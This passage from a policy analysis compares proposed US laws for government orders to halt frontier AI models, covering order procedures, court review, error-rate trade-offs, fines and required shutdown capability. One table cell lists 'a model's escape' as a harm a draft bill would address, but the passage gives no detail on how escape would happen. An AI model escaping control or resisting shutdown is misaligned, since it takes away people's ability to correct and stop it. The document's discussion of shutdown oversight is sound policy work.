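| Anthropic's draft bill | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Similar harm from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape | Probably covered | Private draft |
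| Senate talks | Federal government, with appeal to the courts | Not settled | Not settled | Under discussion |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | Certain emergencies | Not covered | In a House committee |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgment, without notice if the danger was too urgent to allow it. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary or a designated official would have to decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the government would have to show adequate evidence for its order. The provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding.

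Courts could hear only constitutional challenges to the provisional order until a final order replaced it. The June shutdown lasted 18 days, so a similar shutdown could end before any judge considered the evidence. The bill would still improve on what happened in June, because the Secretary would have to give reasons, say what would end the order, and send Congress a copy within three days.

To keep the government from going around these rules, the bill would also bar all federal officials, including the President, from restricting a frontier model by any other means on the ground that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. But an administration could presumably still avoid all the bill's protections by citing a lesser danger to national security and using export controls instead.

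One political appointee, the Secretary, would hold the power. The Secretary would have to consult the new Under Secretary for AI Security but could ignore the advice. According to Lau and colleagues, House Democrats are already investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the family of the current Secretary, Howard Lutnick, influenced his decisions. The inquiry doesn't prove he did anything wrong, but it shows how much a single chokepoint depends on the interests of the person who controls it.

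Anthropic's draft would require the department to persuade a federal judge before suspending a model, and Baker Botts says it would bar all other federal agencies from suspending one. Suppose the department and the judge each fail to act against a dangerous model 10% of the time and each wrongly act against a safe one 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, requiring both to agree cuts wrongful halts from 10% to 1% but raises missed dangers from 10% to 19%. The judge would rely largely on the department's evidence, though, so their errors might not be very independent.

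The better choice depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A paid service wrongly taken offline can return a week later with some lost revenue, but an epidemic can't be undone. This favours letting the department act first for a few days, with a judge reviewing the order before it can continue. Forty-five days is too long for that initial period. Going to court first makes more sense when the danger is serious but will not arrive within days.

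In Senate talks, John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz were revising a 2023 bill. Negotiators considered a duty of care that would let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The draft would also have given the government the power to block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws, as Stan reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). A duty of care has an advantage over an emergency power because it lets the government act on weak safeguards before a danger becomes imminent.

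The talks reportedly stalled at one point, partly because Anthropic objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions. This account warrants some caution because it comes from Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, which summarizes reporting by Punchbowl. In September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill within a week. By November, Cruz was talking about finding common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

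The AI Kill Switch Act has the heaviest fines, at up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, compared with $10 million under the FRONTIER Act, which adds up to ten years in prison for wilful violations. The AI Kill Switch Act would also require companies to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems, which any order to halt a model depends on. Homeland Security could issue the order after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials.

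But its coverage is much too narrow. It applies only to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Read literally, the second test would exclude a new product in its first year, and a model whose developer gave away the weights might never meet it.

California's proposal would add a state power to these federal ones. The developer would have to contain a danger first, and the state would step in only if the developer couldn't or wouldn't. A state order would stay in force during any court challenge. Independent experts would regularly test the shutdown procedures. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra intends to work with the legislature to turn the recommendations into law.

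The FRONTIER Act's limits on state law cover transparency, audits and incident reports, so they might not block a state power to halt models. Such a power would help if the federal government ignored a real danger. But if five states each had it and each independently and wrongly halted 10% of safe models, 41% of safe models would face at least one wrongful order.

None of the federal proposals is likely to become law before the current Congress ends in early January. Lieu wants his bill passed by then, but it has not left the Homeland Security Committee. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), a Russian news report, says that House Republicans hope to pass Obernolte's summer AI bill before Democrats take control. The $100 million a year it mentions for the federal testing centre matches his June draft better than the FRONTIER Act. Trahan may go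 ahead with a revised FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, according to Lau and colleagues.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, but they will still face a Republican president. For that reason, the law firm Crowell & Moring considers the scope and timing of any new law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). So far, the export-control letter is the only power the federal government has used to switch off a frontier model, and the government has published no standard for sending another.
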